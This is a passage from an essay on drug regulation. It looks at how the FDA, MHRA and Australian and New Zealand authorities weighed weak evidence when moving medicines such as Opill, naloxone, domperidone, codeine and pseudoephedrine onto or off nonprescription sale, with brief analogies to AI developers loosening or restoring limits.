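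By 2011 the FDA was ready to remove the age limit for a newer single-pill version, Plan B One-Step, whose maker had run further studies with adolescents. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overruled the agency that December. She argued that the studies did not cover girls of about 11, the youngest who can become pregnant. That was true, but very few 11-year-olds need emergency contraception, and a company would struggle to recruit enough of them for a study. Requiring data that nobody can realistically collect means refusing approval permanently. In April 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, found Sebelius's decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. That June the agency approved Plan B One-Step for sale without an age limit.

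The share of sexually experienced American women aged 15 to 44 who had ever used emergency contraception rose from 11 percent in 2008 to 23 percent in 2015, according to figures cited in *Knowledge of Oral Emergency Contraception Among Pharmacy Students*. Evidence on teenagers in other countries is mixed. *Emergency contraception among Finnish adolescents* describes a British study that found over-the-counter sale had no effect on use by girls aged 16 to 19, and a Canadian one that found an increase among those aged 15 to 19. These figures don't test Galson's prediction, which was about unsafe sex, and higher use could simply mean that more women got emergency contraception in time.

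### Opill and its unreliable trial

Opill contains norgestrel, a progestin, and no estrogen, the hormone responsible for many of the safety concerns about other contraceptive pills. The FDA approved it for prescription in 1973 under the name Ovrette, and the manufacturer stopped selling it in 2005 for commercial reasons. HRA Pharma, now part of Perrigo, applied in June 2022 to sell it over the counter. A woman has to take a pill like this at about the same time every day, because the hormone is nearly gone from her blood after 24 hours. In its briefing document for the advisers, the FDA (2023) therefore asked mainly whether women would take it on schedule without a doctor's advice, and whether those who should not take it would avoid it.

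In HRA's label comprehension study of 477 people, 7 of the 14 key messages missed the target, which required the lower end of the confidence interval for comprehension to reach 90 percent. Nearly everyone understood that they should take one tablet at the same time every day. But only 83 percent understood that they needed a condom or other barrier for two days after a missed or late pill, and only 76 percent understood that Opill is not a morning-after pill. Among people with limited literacy, 56 percent understood that it is not a morning-after pill. The FDA treats such thresholds as targets, so missing them does not automatically prevent approval.

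The ACCESS trial began with a self-selection phase of 1,772 people. The FDA judged that 92 of them should not have used the pill or should have asked a doctor first, and that only 25 of those 92 (27 percent) made the right choice. HRA put the figure at 85 percent, partly because it counted people who wrongly called the pill suitable but then didn't buy it as having declined it. The FDA rejected this because people might not buy the pill for reasons unrelated to health. The FDA's figure may be somewhat low, because the study gave people no way to consult a doctor before they answered.

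Even on the FDA's figures, though, people who chose Opill were wrong far less often than people who chose lovastatin. Of the 1,550 people who judged Opill suitable for themselves, 67 were wrong, or about 4 percent. In Merck's last study, lovastatin was unsuitable for about three-quarters of the people who decided to buy it. The error rate was lower for Opill because the pill suited about 95 percent of the people who came to the study, so few people could make that mistake. Those it didn't suit were not much better at ruling themselves out than the people for whom lovastatin was unsuitable.

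ACCESS then followed 883 people who used the pill for up to 24 weeks. They bought it at pharmacies and clinics or through a remote site, for $10 a month, and recorded each dose in an electronic diary. FDA reviewers found that 261 users had reported taking more tablets than the study had supplied to them. HRA had not designed its checks to catch this. Participants could fill in diary entries up to ten days late, were asked up to four times whether they had taken another tablet, and were paid for every day they completed. HRA thought the worst over-reporters were probably motivated by the payments, but the FDA considered this speculative. HRA later interviewed 76 of the 261, and almost half said they had over-reported by accident. The FDA gave their explanations little weight because the interviews took place one to three years after they had joined the trial.

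The other 622 users might also have over-reported, without exceeding the number of tablets they had. In *Decisional Memorandum* (2023), Karen Murry, the deputy director of the FDA's nonprescription drugs office, explained why she approved Opill. She wrote that 39 percent of these users recorded more than one tablet on at least one day. She thought it more likely that people had over-reported than that they had taken several pills a day, but she could not be certain.

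The trial's results therefore depend heavily on how the analyst treats the doubtful records. One target was for the share of users who took the pill on at least 85 percent of days.

| Treatment of the records | Users who took the pill on at least 85% of days (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| HRA's main analysis, which leaves out days with no diary entry | 85% (82 to 87) |
| Also leaving out the 261 users with impossible totals | 83% (80 to 86) |
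| Counting those 261 users as failures instead | 59% (55 to 62) |
| Also counting days with no entry as missed pills | 49% (46 to 53) |

The lower end of the interval had to reach 85 percent, so even HRA's own analysis fell short of the threshold. *A review of recommendations, efficacy, and patient safety for over-the-counter norgestrel* still cites the 85 percent as a sign of high adherence.

### Pregnancy without the pill against imperfect use of it

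The pregnancies in the trial were more useful evidence than the diaries. Researchers measure how often a contraceptive fails with the Pearl Index, the number of pregnancies per 100 women in a year of use:

Pearl Index = pregnancies × 13 × 100 / number of 28-day cycles of use

The 13 is the number of such cycles in a year. HRA counted 6 pregnancies in ACCESS, for an index of 2.2, while the FDA counted 9, for an index of 3.4. When the FDA left out the 261 users with impossible totals, the index rose to 4.4, with a confidence interval of 1.9 to 8.8. FDA reviewers expected the index to be about 7 or somewhat higher in everyday use.

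Condoms and spermicides, which are already sold without prescription, have indices between 14 and 28. About 85 percent of women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year, and 35 percent of participants were using none at the start of ACCESS. FDA analysts estimated that 38 to 41 percent of all participants would have become pregnant within a year if they had kept to their existing methods.

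These figures are rough. The researchers lost contact with a quarter of users before the trial ended, and some of them may have had pregnancies that went unrecorded. But if 11 of those 225 people did, the FDA's index of 3.4 would rise only to about 7.5, still roughly half the lowest figure for condoms and spermicides. So although the trial was a poor measure of how regularly people take the pill, they would have to take it very irregularly before it did worse than those alternatives.

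Some buyers will switch to Opill from a more effective method. Implants and intrauterine devices fail for 1 percent of women or fewer in the first year. If Opill's index is 7, a woman who replaces one of these with Opill raises her risk of pregnancy by about 6 percentage points, while a woman who was using no contraception lowers hers by about 78. About 13 women would have to switch from an implant or device to offset one who had used nothing. That ratio seems unlikely, because Opill's main attraction is that it avoids a doctor's appointment, and a woman with an implant has already had hers.

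The pill itself could also hurt some women. Progestins can make some cancers grow, and anyone who has had breast cancer should not take Opill. HRA showed the label to 206 women with current or past breast cancer, and by the FDA's count 95 percent correctly said the pill was not for them. Only 5 percent of these women had limited literacy, so the true rate is probably lower. Murry accepted that a few women with such cancers would take the pill and that some might get worse as a result. She weighed this against roughly 3 million unintended pregnancies a year in the United States, which raise the risks of premature birth and maternal depression, among other harms. She also noted that 11 of the 206 women were already using hormonal contraception when they joined the study, so requiring a prescription did not reliably prevent this mistake either.

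Murry called the unreliable diaries the hardest part of the decision. She thought Opill might prevent only a modest number of pregnancies if the FDA's worst-case analyses were right, and could prevent many more if they were wrong. Either way, she expected more benefit than harm. Two FDA reviewers also recommended putting a reminder about backup contraception on the blister pack and a statement on the front of the box that Opill is not emergency contraception. HRA agreed to both changes.

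### Why the advisers were unanimous

The advisers voted 17 to 0 for approval in May 2023. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Joint Meeting* (2023), they relied mainly on broad clinical experience, along with the data presented, and stressed that the agency should not delay the pill's release. Many argued that adolescents and people with limited literacy had the most to gain, because they have the most unintended pregnancies and the most trouble getting to a doctor. But a group's great need for contraception doesn't show that its members will use this pill correctly, and the minutes record that the advisers did not comment on how little the data showed about whether they would.

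The panel members had more doubts than their unanimous vote suggests, as their explanations in HBW Insight's *Advisory Panel Members On Unanimous Vote Recommending US FDA Approve OTC Birth Control* show. Sabrina Everhart, the patient representative, had reservations about whether adolescents and people with limited literacy could choose well with only the label to guide them. She suggested keeping the pill behind the pharmacy counter if the FDA shared those doubts. Several members said that the public speakers, 35 of whom supported the switch and two of whom did not, had moved them. The speakers were not a representative sample, but they described obstacles that the trial was not designed to measure.

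Suzanne Robotti, the acting consumer representative, criticized ACCESS for having no comparison group. Without one, the trial could not show whether women who bought the pill themselves used it any worse than women with a prescription, and she doubted that even perfect data would have been much use. If prescription users also miss pills, a mediocre adherence figure is little reason to keep the prescription requirement. The same objection applies to Merck's statin studies, but it helped Opill more because the drug was so safe.

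Some of the missing evidence existed outside the trial. *Interest in Continued Use After Participation in a Study of Over-the-Counter Progestin-Only Pills* notes that contraceptive pills are available without a prescription in more than 100 countries, and cites research showing that women can screen themselves with a simple checklist. It also cites research in which women who bought pills over the counter kept taking them longer than women with prescriptions, though women who choose to buy their own pills may simply be more motivated.

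### Naloxone: the FDA writes the label itself

Naloxone blocks the effects of opioids and can restart the breathing of someone who has overdosed. By 2019 many public health experts wanted it sold over the counter, but drug companies were not applying for approval to do so. According to the American Hospital Association (2019), FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb said some stakeholders saw the required consumer studies as a barrier. The agency therefore took what Gottlieb called an "unprecedented step" and designed a model label itself, with pictograms showing how to give the drug.

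The FDA then paid for a label comprehension study, which it describes in *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study*. Contractors interviewed 710 adults and adolescents, including 430 adults who used opioids or had a friend or relative who did. Participants generally understood the label well. However, Citeline's *FDA's OTC Naloxone Model Labels Confirmed In CONFER Study* reports that some people missed the instruction to call emergency services immediately after giving the dose. This is troubling because naloxone can wear off before the opioid does. The FDA still considered the label good enough for companies to use, although each company had to add and test the instructions for its own device, according to RTI International, which ran the study.

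The first successful application was for Narcan, a nasal spray, in March 2023. An FDA presentation lists the new material in the application: a review of safety reports from 2016 to 2021, the tested label, and a study in which people used the device in a simulated emergency. It lists no actual use study.

An actual use study would have been hard to run and would probably have added little. Researchers cannot predict who will overdose, and the person giving naloxone is usually a bystander. If researchers handed out thousands of sprays, most would go unused, and the people who did use one would often be too busy to record what they did. Mistakes in self-selection were also less of a worry than with a statin or a contraceptive, because naloxone does almost nothing to someone who has not taken opioids. In someone dependent on them, it can cause sudden withdrawal, which is miserable but much less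 dangerous than an untreated overdose. Giving naloxone wrongly therefore usually does little harm compared with having none during an overdose, when the person may die. The most important thing to establish was that people could work the device under pressure, and a simulation can test that fairly well.

Delay was also unusually harmful. *Implementation of Medication Disposal Programs and Availability of Same-Day Naloxone at Community Pharmacies* reports 81,083 opioid deaths in the United States in 2023, or about 220 a day. More naloxone would have prevented only some of them, but even a small share would be many lives. Even so, four years passed between the model label and the first approval. The FDA could make an application cheaper but could not require a company to submit one.

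### Price and availability after the naloxone switch

The switch changed less than it might seem, because every state already let pharmacists supply naloxone without an individual prescription. But many pharmacies did not have it. *Naloxone Availability and Cost After Transition to an Over-the-Counter Product* cites earlier studies in which researchers posing as customers could get it the same day at between 23.5 percent of pharmacies, in California, and 96.1 percent, in Massachusetts.

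Access was still uneven after the switch. *Availability of Naloxone in Retail Pharmacies Following Introduction of Over-the-Counter Status* found that 61.4 percent of 1,108 pharmacies nationwide had naloxone available the same day without a prescription, at an average price of about 52 dollars. Many kept it at the pharmacy counter rather than on open shelves. Chains and pharmacies in whiter neighbourhoods were more likely to have it. *Community-Originated Research to Identify Access Gaps in Over-the-Counter Naloxone Availability in Connecticut Pharmacies* found that most pharmacies in the state charged between 40 and 50 dollars, but one charged 180. Only about a fifth had a sign saying they stocked it, and every sign was in English only.

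A price of 50 dollars is a serious obstacle for many of the people most likely to witness an overdose. Before the approval, someone with insurance might have paid much less. *Naloxone Accessibility Under the State Standing Order Across Mississippi* warned that over-the-counter naloxone could be too expensive for many people in that state if they had to pay the full price.

These studies counted packs and prices, so they do not show how many people bought naloxone, carried it or used it. Older research linked laws that widened access to naloxone with fewer opioid deaths, which is encouraging, but those laws differed from the over-the-counter switch. Deaths also fell in 2023, but changes in the fentanyl supply, rather than the switch, may explain part of the recent decline. The FDA had good reason to ask for less evidence before approving the switch, but that does not show that the switch saved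 many lives. Whether it did depends heavily on price.

### How the two kinds of harm set the standard of proof

A little decision theory makes the reasoning behind these approvals clearer. Let p be the probability that a switch would do more good than harm, B the net benefit if it does, and H the net harm if it does not. Approval has the better expected result when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when

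p > H / (H + B)

A regulator should be more than 90 percent sure before approving a drug whose possible harm is nine times its possible benefit, but 10 percent is enough if the benefit is nine times the harm. Naloxone's possible harm was small and its possible benefit very large, so a label study and a simulation could suffice. Opill's possible harm was low for most users and it could prevent many pregnancies, so the regulator could approve it despite an unreliable trial.

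The formula treats the decision as final, but a regulator can also wait for better evidence, and the public loses the benefit of approval in the meantime. ACCESS began in September 2019 and HRA applied in June 2022, so another trial might have delayed Opill by almost three years. If the pill prevented just one in a thousand of the 3 million unintended pregnancies each year, a three-year delay would mean about 9,000 more. A new trial would have been worth the delay only if it had a realistic chance of changing the decision.

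This reasoning is easy to abuse, because whoever decides what counts as harm can also decide how much proof to require. Galson and Sebelius also weighed harms, but they gave great weight to a possible change in young girls' behaviour, for which the evidence was thin, and apparently much less to the pregnancies that delay would cause. Murry's case for Opill is stronger because much of it can be checked. She named the alternatives, gave their failure rates, and said which groups of women the approval might hurt. An AI developer who wants to relax a limit on weak evidence, on the grounds that blocking people does harm, should likewise say who is being blocked, what they use instead, how much worse off they are, and who would probably be hurt if the limit were relaxed.

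Some critics think the FDA approved Opill too easily. NCHR (2023), a nonprofit think tank that studies medical products, told the advisers that pre-teens and young teenagers might use the pill inappropriately, and agreed with FDA scientists that the trial's results could not be generalized to them. The trial's users included no 11-year-olds and only three 12-year-olds. NCHR was not especially worried about missed pills, since women with prescriptions miss them too. In the label study, just 66 percent of those aged 11 to 14 understood that they needed backup contraception after a late or missed pill. *Oral Contraceptive Knowledge Among Adolescents and Young Women* (Leong, Barnard and colleagues, 2026) found that 700 Americans aged 16 to 24 scored an average of 4 out of 9 on questions about contraceptive pills, although almost two-thirds were at least slightly interested in buying them without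 a prescription. These respondents had no Opill label to consult, so the result shows how much the label needs to explain but not whether it explains it successfully.

Others think the FDA still asks for too much. Eve Espey, an obstetrician on the Opill panel, said that only a very high level of concern could justify rejecting a drug with such a long safety record. Her argument is persuasive about the drug's side effects, but years of prescription use are weaker evidence of how a 13-year-old will follow the instructions alone. Still, the pill probably lowers a sexually active 13-year-old's chance of pregnancy even if she takes it irregularly, unless she would otherwise have used something better.

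Pamela Shaw, a biostatistician who also voted yes, suggested that the FDA could approve the pill and collect any further data it needed at the same time. This seems like the best answer to both sets of critics, since it would not keep anyone waiting and could still reveal a problem. Murry did not make the approval conditional on another trial. In her memo, she instead asked future applicants to show that their diaries work before they start their main study, which will help with the next drug but won't show how regularly people take Opill.

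## Codeine and domperidone: putting restrictions back

Pamela Shaw's suggestion that the FDA approve Opill and collect more data afterwards only works if a regulator can spot a bad switch and undo it. Regulators call returning a nonprescription medicine to prescription-only status a reverse switch. They can clear a medicine from pharmacy shelves in two days, but they have often taken years to decide to do so, partly because people harmed by a medicine may never report the harm.

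### Domperidone: sixteen years on pharmacy sale

Domperidone relieves nausea. Its injectable form came off the market in 1985 because of side effects on the heart, but experts long regarded the tablets as well tolerated, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *OTC domperidone will be missed*. In 1998 the UK moved the tablets from prescription to pharmacy sale, for symptoms such as bloating and nausea after meals. In 2010 the MHRA extended the licence to nausea and vomiting lasting less than 48 hours. It acknowledged that pharmacists had few other treatments for these symptoms and often had to send people to a doctor.

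It was reasonable to treat the tablets differently, since an injection can put far more of a drug into the blood at once. But the 1985 withdrawal also gave a reason to look for heart problems with the tablets, because any rare harm they caused would probably be of that kind.

In 2011, within a year of the 2010 decision, the manufacturers drew attention to worrying findings from epidemiological studies. Belgium's medicines authority asked for a Europe-wide review, which began in 2013. The review confirmed a small increase in the risk of sudden cardiac death and of serious ventricular arrhythmia, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The risk was greatest for people who were over 60, took more than 30 milligrams a day, or took certain other medicines.

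Individual reports are a poor way to detect this kind of harm, because older people sometimes die suddenly without taking domperidone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 100,000 older people would die suddenly over some period, and the drug raises that to 15. Ten of those 15 users would have died anyway, and nobody could tell from a single case whether the drug caused the death. Researchers could detect the five extra deaths only by comparing large groups of users and non-users.

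The MHRA sent the review's advice to health professionals on 25 April 2014. Its independent advisers, the Commission on Human Medicines, then concluded that people needed a medical assessment before taking domperidone. In its recall notice of 3 September, *Motilium 10 10mg Tablets and Motilium Instants10mg* (2014), the MHRA gave pharmacies and wholesalers 48 hours to act and told them to quarantine their remaining stock. From 4 September, domperidone was available only on prescription.

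The reversal therefore came 16 years after the switch and about three years after the manufacturers' warning. Pharmacies kept selling the tablets for 19 weeks after the April advice. The 48 hours was only the time it took to clear the packs from the shelves. A hosted AI model has no packs to collect, so a developer can cut off access more easily, as the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed.

The risk to any one customer was small, and the MHRA did not treat recent buyers as an emergency. In *Domperidone* (2014), its advice to health professionals, the MHRA said that people who wanted to keep taking the tablets should raise it at their next routine visit, and that only those with symptoms such as fainting or chest pain needed to see a doctor straight away. The notices do not estimate how many pharmacy customers the drug harmed, so it is hard to say how much harm the delay caused.

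### Codeine linctus: a decision based on weak signals

Domperidone harmed people who used it as intended, whereas the main problem with codeine linctus, an opioid cough syrup, was misuse. British pharmacies could sell it without a prescription, and some buyers mixed it with fizzy drinks and promethazine, a sedating antihistamine, to make a recreational drink called Purple Drank. Press reports of this had been increasing since 2019.

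The official figures were surprisingly small. The MHRA's *Codeine linctus (codeine oral solutions)* lists three reports of addiction to the syrup, not counting suspected cases that people described in a later public consultation. The UK's poison information service received 19 calls about the syrup or a related cough syrup, pholcodine, between January 2017 and May 2022.

The MHRA thought that many cases of addiction had gone unreported, since people who use codeine recreationally have little reason to tell a regulator. The number of reports is roughly

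reports = cases × share of cases that people report

Three reports suggest about 30 cases if people report one case in ten, and about 3,000 if they report one in a thousand. The MHRA did not know what share of cases people reported, so the reports were good evidence that addiction happened but almost no evidence of how often.

Death records were also limited, because the MHRA could not work out from them how many deaths involved linctus. Annual deaths involving codeine rose from 88 in 2011 to 200 in 2021, not counting those involving products that combine it with another drug such as paracetamol. But those figures may include people who were prescribed codeine, and the records often do not show whether someone took a syrup or a tablet.

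Pharmacists had seen much more than these figures show. The MHRA's *Consultation response on proposal to make codeine linctus and codeine oral solutions* (2024) includes their accounts of customers who phoned ahead, went from one pharmacy to another, or asked others to buy it for them. One respondent's mother-in-law had bought several bottles a week. When local pharmacies stopped selling to her, she sent other people, and later used several online pharmacies. Many pharmacists preferred not to stock the syrup.

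British law requires a prescription if people frequently misuse a medicine in a way that could endanger health. In deciding this, the regulator must consider whether misuse is likely to create a substantial risk of abuse, lead to addiction or serve illegal purposes. This test allowed the MHRA to act without knowing how many people the syrup had harmed.

The syrup's benefits were also small. There is little evidence that it helps with short-term coughs, and pharmacies sell other remedies for those. It may work for coughs lasting more than eight weeks, but someone with such a cough should see a doctor anyway. Comparing harms justified approving naloxone on limited evidence, and it can also justify a restriction that takes little away from legitimate users.

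### Who supported the change

The MHRA received 992 responses to its consultation, with 59 percent supporting the change and 36 percent opposing it. Health professionals supported it 419 to 140, while members of the public opposed it 151 to 64, so the overall majority depended on who chose to respond. Both groups knew something useful, since professionals had seen the persistent buyers and ordinary customers stood to lose a convenient cough medicine, but neither group was a representative sample.

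Opponents doubted that the restriction would stop misuse. Weaker tablets combining codeine with paracetamol or ibuprofen stayed on pharmacy sale, and the Scottish Drugs Forum warned that people would dissolve these instead and take dangerous amounts of paracetamol or ibuprofen.

PAGB, the trade association for makers of nonprescription medicines, supported making codeine linctus prescription-only and said the change showed that the reclassification system was effective, according to the MHRA's *Codeine linctus to be reclassified to a prescription-only medicine* (2024). Companies put up more of a fight in New Zealand, where the government put all codeine back on prescription. HBW Insight's *New Zealand Reverse-Switches Codeine Judging Risks Outweigh Benefits* reports that their protests "fell on deaf ears". A plausible explanation for the difference is that companies had much less to lose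 from restrictions on a cough syrup that many pharmacies no longer stocked than from restrictions on codeine painkillers.

### What each surveillance tool misses

Regulators combine several sources of information because each has a different blind spot.

| Tool | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reports | New or unusual harms | Harms that people hide or do not connect with the medicine, and how common any harm is |
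| Poison centre calls | Sudden changes in overdoses | Slowly developing addiction, and overdoses that nobody calls about |
| Death records | The gravest outcomes | Often the exact product and how the person got it |
| Sales data | How much people buy | Who takes the medicine, and why |
| Prescribing and dispensing records | Whether patients move to prescriptions or to other drugs | Nonprescription purchases, and sometimes private prescriptions |
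| Surveys and cohort studies, which follow the same people over time | How individuals change what they take | People who refuse to take part or hide their use, and rare harms |

Two tools can also produce conflicting results. After Australia restricted codeine, sales data suggested that people were buying more paracetamol and ibuprofen. But a cohort study of regular codeine users, *The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use*, found they were taking lower doses of both drugs a year later. Both findings could be true, because national sales include millions of people who never used codeine regularly. The cohort study is better evidence about regular users, provided they reported their use honestly.

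Much research on Australian opioid use relies on claims from the national subsidy scheme, which leave out private prescriptions. Cangadis‐Douglass, Xia and colleagues (2024) note in *Impact of codeine rescheduling on prescribing of codeine and other opioids* that such data underestimated the country's opioid use by up to 12.4 percent in 2014. This gap matters for codeine because many of the low-dose codeine prescriptions were unsubsidised.

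AI developers who run their own models can see every request, which gives them an advantage over drug regulators. But like a single pharmacy whose customer also buys elsewhere, they can miss a harmful project that someone splits across several accounts or companies so that each part looks innocent. Request logs also rarely show what someone did with an answer.

### Where the years go

| Medicine | Early warning | Restriction in force | Time between them |
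|---|---|---|---|
| Domperidone, UK | Manufacturers' warning, 2011 | September 2014 | About 3 years |
| Codeine linctus, UK | Press reports of misuse, from 2019 | February 2024 | About 5 years |
| Codeine painkillers, Australia | Collected cases of harm, June 2008 | February 2018 | Nearly 10 years |

Weak data explain only part of these delays. In October 2022, the MHRA's advisers recommended making codeine linctus prescription-only, but the public consultation did not open until July 2023. It ran for four weeks, and the MHRA announced its decision six months after it closed, 16 months after the advisers' recommendation.

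In Australia, trying a milder restriction first and then giving long notice of the stricter one added to the wait. By June 2008, researchers had collected 77 cases of dependence and serious physical harm from nonprescription tablets containing codeine and ibuprofen. In 2010 the country limited codeine painkillers to sale by a pharmacist (Cairns, Brown and Buckley, 2016, *The impact of codeine re-scheduling on misuse*). The regulator announced the move to prescription-only sale in December 2016, and it took effect 14 months later. Trying the milder restriction first was sensible, since it might have been enough, but a regulator that does this without setting a date to check the results can delay a needed restriction by years.

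Advance notice of a restriction gives doctors and patients time to prepare, but it also lets people stock up. The MHRA avoided this with codeine linctus by telling pharmacists to treat their existing stock as prescription-only straight away, before companies had changed the packs.

The FDA moved much faster with metaproterenol, an inhaled drug that opens the airways of people with asthma. It allowed over-the-counter sale in 1982 and reversed the decision in 1983. The FDA's *Rulemaking History for OTC Bronchodilator Drug Products* lists notices of an advisory committee meeting in April and May of that year. The main reason for the reversal was opposition from medical specialists, according to Pink Sheet. Presumably they feared that people with worsening asthma would keep using the inhaler instead of seeing a doctor.

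The FDA reversed this decision quickly because it did not wait for data showing harm. It could have asked the same specialists before it allowed the sale, so the case is better evidence for early consultation than for good surveillance. The case also shows how hard a reversal can be to undo. In 1984 the FDA told the manufacturer, Boehringer Ingelheim, that it would accept a new application but advised it to win the support of medical groups first. When Boehringer later applied, it had no new studies, and no group had officially endorsed the switch. A pharmacists' association wanted sale by pharmacists only, at least for a while, but the FDA had already rejected that idea for ibuprofen, saying nobody had shown a public health need for it.

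### What happened after Australia restricted codeine

Restoring restrictions can fail if people switch to another drug. Australia is the best place to check for this because several research groups measured what happened after February 2018.

Cairns, Schaffer and colleagues, in *Codeine use and harms in Australia*, used an interrupted time series. This method compares the trend before a change with the trend after it, usually by fitting an equation such as

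y = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

where y is the number of poisonings in month t, T is the month of the change, and D is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The model estimates the sudden jump (c) separately from any change in the slope (d), so a decline that was already under way does not count as an effect of the new rule. The researchers left out January 2017 to January 2018, when people already knew that the restriction was coming and might have changed their behaviour.

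They counted intentional opioid overdoses reported to the New South Wales poisons centre, which takes half of Australia's poisoning calls. They also examined national sales.

| Measure | Change after February 2018 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Codeine poisonings | −50.8% (−79.0 to −22.6) |
| High-strength codeine poisonings | −37.2% (−82.3 to +8) |
| Poisonings with other opioids | −4.4% (−33.3 to +24.4) |
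| All opioid poisonings | −35.8% (−51.2 to −20.4) |
| Low-strength codeine sales | −87.3% (−88.5 to −85.9) |
| High-strength codeine sales | −4.0% (−19.6 to +14.6) |

Only low-strength codeine had changed status. Poisonings with it fell by 79 percent, according to Painaustralia's *Codeine use and harms in Australia*, a summary of the study. The interval for other opioids runs from a fall of a third to a rise of almost a quarter, so that result alone cannot rule out that people switched to them. The fall in opioid poisonings overall is stronger evidence against this, because it would have been much smaller if most people had moved to another opioid.

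*Rescheduling codeine‐containing analgesics reduced codeine‐related hospital presentations* (Harris, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) found a similar drop at one Brisbane hospital. The hospital's toxicology unit treated 163 codeine cases in the 12 months before the change and 77 in the 12 months after. Cases involving the affected products fell from 111 to 17. Cases involving 30-milligram products, which had always needed a prescription, went from 52 to 60, and cases involving other opioids went from 185 to 178. Codeine cases had been rising in earlier years, so the drop did not continue an existing decline.

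This was a simple comparison at a single hospital, and some patients may have gone elsewhere. That is less likely to explain the result because the unit's total number of poisonings rose from 2,235 to 2,516. But poisonings without codeine rose by about 18 percent, and the study tested only for a shift to other opioids, so some people may have overdosed on a different kind of drug instead. One codeine patient died before the change and two died after it, too few to compare.

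Some people did ask their doctors for codeine. Cangadis‐Douglass and colleagues studied records from 464 general practices in the state of Victoria for the two years before and after the change. Immediately after the change, the number of patients with codeine prescriptions rose by about 76 per 10,000 compared with the trend for other opioids, then gradually declined towards its old level. Prescribing of other opioids did not change. Most people who had bought codeine over the counter therefore do not seem to have become long-term codeine patients.

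The Australian Medical Association said a 50 percent drop in the supply of codeine proved the decision right, according to HBW Insight. That is weak evidence by itself, because making any medicine harder to get will reduce its sales, whether or not people were misusing it. The drop in poisonings is much better evidence.

The Australian results may not carry over to other drugs. The cohort study of regular codeine users cites a global review of similar restrictions, which found that people often increased their use of other substances. When the United States tightened control of hydrocodone, a stronger opioid, doctors prescribed less of it but more of other opioids.

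### Pseudoephedrine: a restriction that missed its target

New Zealand's restrictions on pseudoephedrine show what happens when suppliers can adapt. The drug clears a blocked nose, but criminals can also turn it into methamphetamine. Pharmacies sold it freely until 2004, when the government made it a controlled drug that people could still buy without a prescription. In 2011 it became prescription-only.

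The Ministry of Health later concluded that the restriction had failed. According to its *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024), officials estimated in 2009 that at least 10 percent of New Zealand's methamphetamine was made from pseudoephedrine sold in the country. Cutting off that source may therefore have left most of the supply untouched, and traffickers imported more of the finished drug. In surveys of frequent drug users, methamphetamine generally became cheaper and easier to get after 2011. Prices might have fallen even further without the restriction, so it may have had some effect, but any lasting benefit was too small to see.

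Those surveys covered 2006 to 2016, and their results came out in 2017. Pseudoephedrine did not return to pharmacy sale until 2024, after a new coalition government promised the change in its 100-day plan. So a failed restriction can stay in place for years after evidence shows it isn't working, just as an unsafe switch can.

The *Medicines (Pseudoephedrine) Amendment Regulations 2024* took effect on 21 March, 13 years after pseudoephedrine became prescription-only. 1News' *Cold and flu meds with pseudoephedrine now back on the shelves* (2024) reported that several products were on sale by 20 May. The Ministry of Health held no formal public consultation because time was so short. It warned of robberies, small home laboratories and people buying packs from one pharmacy after another. Pharmacists must record each buyer's name and address, according to the ministry, but no electronic system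 connects the records of different pharmacies.

The ministry planned to write an evaluation plan in advance and to check, one year after the products returned, whether these risks had materialised. This is close to a reversal plan, but the impact statement does not specify any result that would bring the restriction back.

The manufacturer Reckitt Benckiser now wants to sell one-day packs of pseudoephedrine from open pharmacy shelves. Its *Application for the reclassification of pseudoephedrine* (2026) argues that police have been watching pharmacy crime closely and that there have been only a few isolated thefts. But people who buy pseudoephedrine to make methamphetamine don't need to steal it, so a low theft rate is little evidence about purchases. Pharmacies sold 285,802 packs in the year to mid-March 2026, according to News Wire's *Pseudoephedrine could go back on open pharmacy shelves*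 (2026). Reckitt calculated that 5.4 percent of New Zealanders had bought one, assuming that each pack went to a different person. That assumption leaves out repeat buyers, who are the people anyone looking for diversion needs to find. The national classification committee scheduled the application for its meeting on 28 October 2026.

Wastewater tests can measure how much methamphetamine a population takes, but they do not show where it came from. *Meth use hits record high as election campaigning starts* (Hickey, 2026) reports that use surged in 2024 and reached a record two million doses in one week of April 2026. A simple before-and-after comparison would be poor grounds for blaming the return of pseudoephedrine, because no evidence connects the two and imports already supplied much of the market.

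Australia did build a system to track buyers, called Project Stop. Reckitt cites an evaluation that found it kept some pseudoephedrine from being diverted but had no appreciable effect on methamphetamine production. *Legislation changes requirements for pharmacists* (O'Donoghue, 2026) reports that in July 2026 New South Wales stopped requiring pharmacists to record pseudoephedrine sales. If the records were not reducing harm, dropping them saves pharmacists work. But the state will find it harder to notice if criminals return to pharmacies.

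### What reversals cost legitimate users

The 2011 rule reduced New Zealanders' access to pseudoephedrine for colds much more than it implied. They could still get it on prescription, but few people see a doctor about a cold and doctors rarely prescribed it. Companies let their product approvals lapse, and by the start of 2024 no approved product was left. Many brands had switched to phenylephrine, which does not seem to work as a decongestant when swallowed, so for years many people with blocked noses were paying for a drug that probably did nothing for them.

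In Britain, codeine linctus stayed available on prescription, but people who pay the prescription charge would pay more than a bottle used to cost. Respondents to the consultation also worried about people who struggle to get a doctor's appointment, including those in rural areas and deaf people whose doctors offer telephone appointments.

Australia's restriction affected a much larger group. In 2013, people bought 56 percent of codeine painkillers over the counter, according to *Dental opioid prescribing rates after the up-scheduling of codeine in Australia*. Most of them may have lost little, since *Impact of Removing Nonprescription Codeine in Australia* describes limited evidence that low doses of codeine add much to the pain relief from paracetamol or ibuprofen. Cangadis‐Douglass and colleagues suggest that fears of worse outcomes for patients did not come true, but their data record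 prescriptions rather than pain, so they would not include someone who stopped taking codeine and put up with a headache.

Access to prescriptions was also uneven. People from the least disadvantaged fifth of areas made up 32.6 percent of those prescribed codeine before the change and 36.2 percent of those prescribed it only afterwards. The share from the most disadvantaged areas fell from 11.4 to 9.2 percent. A prescription requirement is probably hardest on people who have trouble seeing a doctor.

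Pharmacists had no similar product to offer in place of domperidone, so people they could have treated had to see a doctor. The Pharmaceutical Journal accepted the reasons for the reversal but complained that pharmacies got too little warning to train their staff in what to tell customers. A public warning would probably not have made people hoard a nausea tablet, as it might have with an addictive medicine, so the MHRA could have used the 19 weeks after its April advice to prepare pharmacists for the change.

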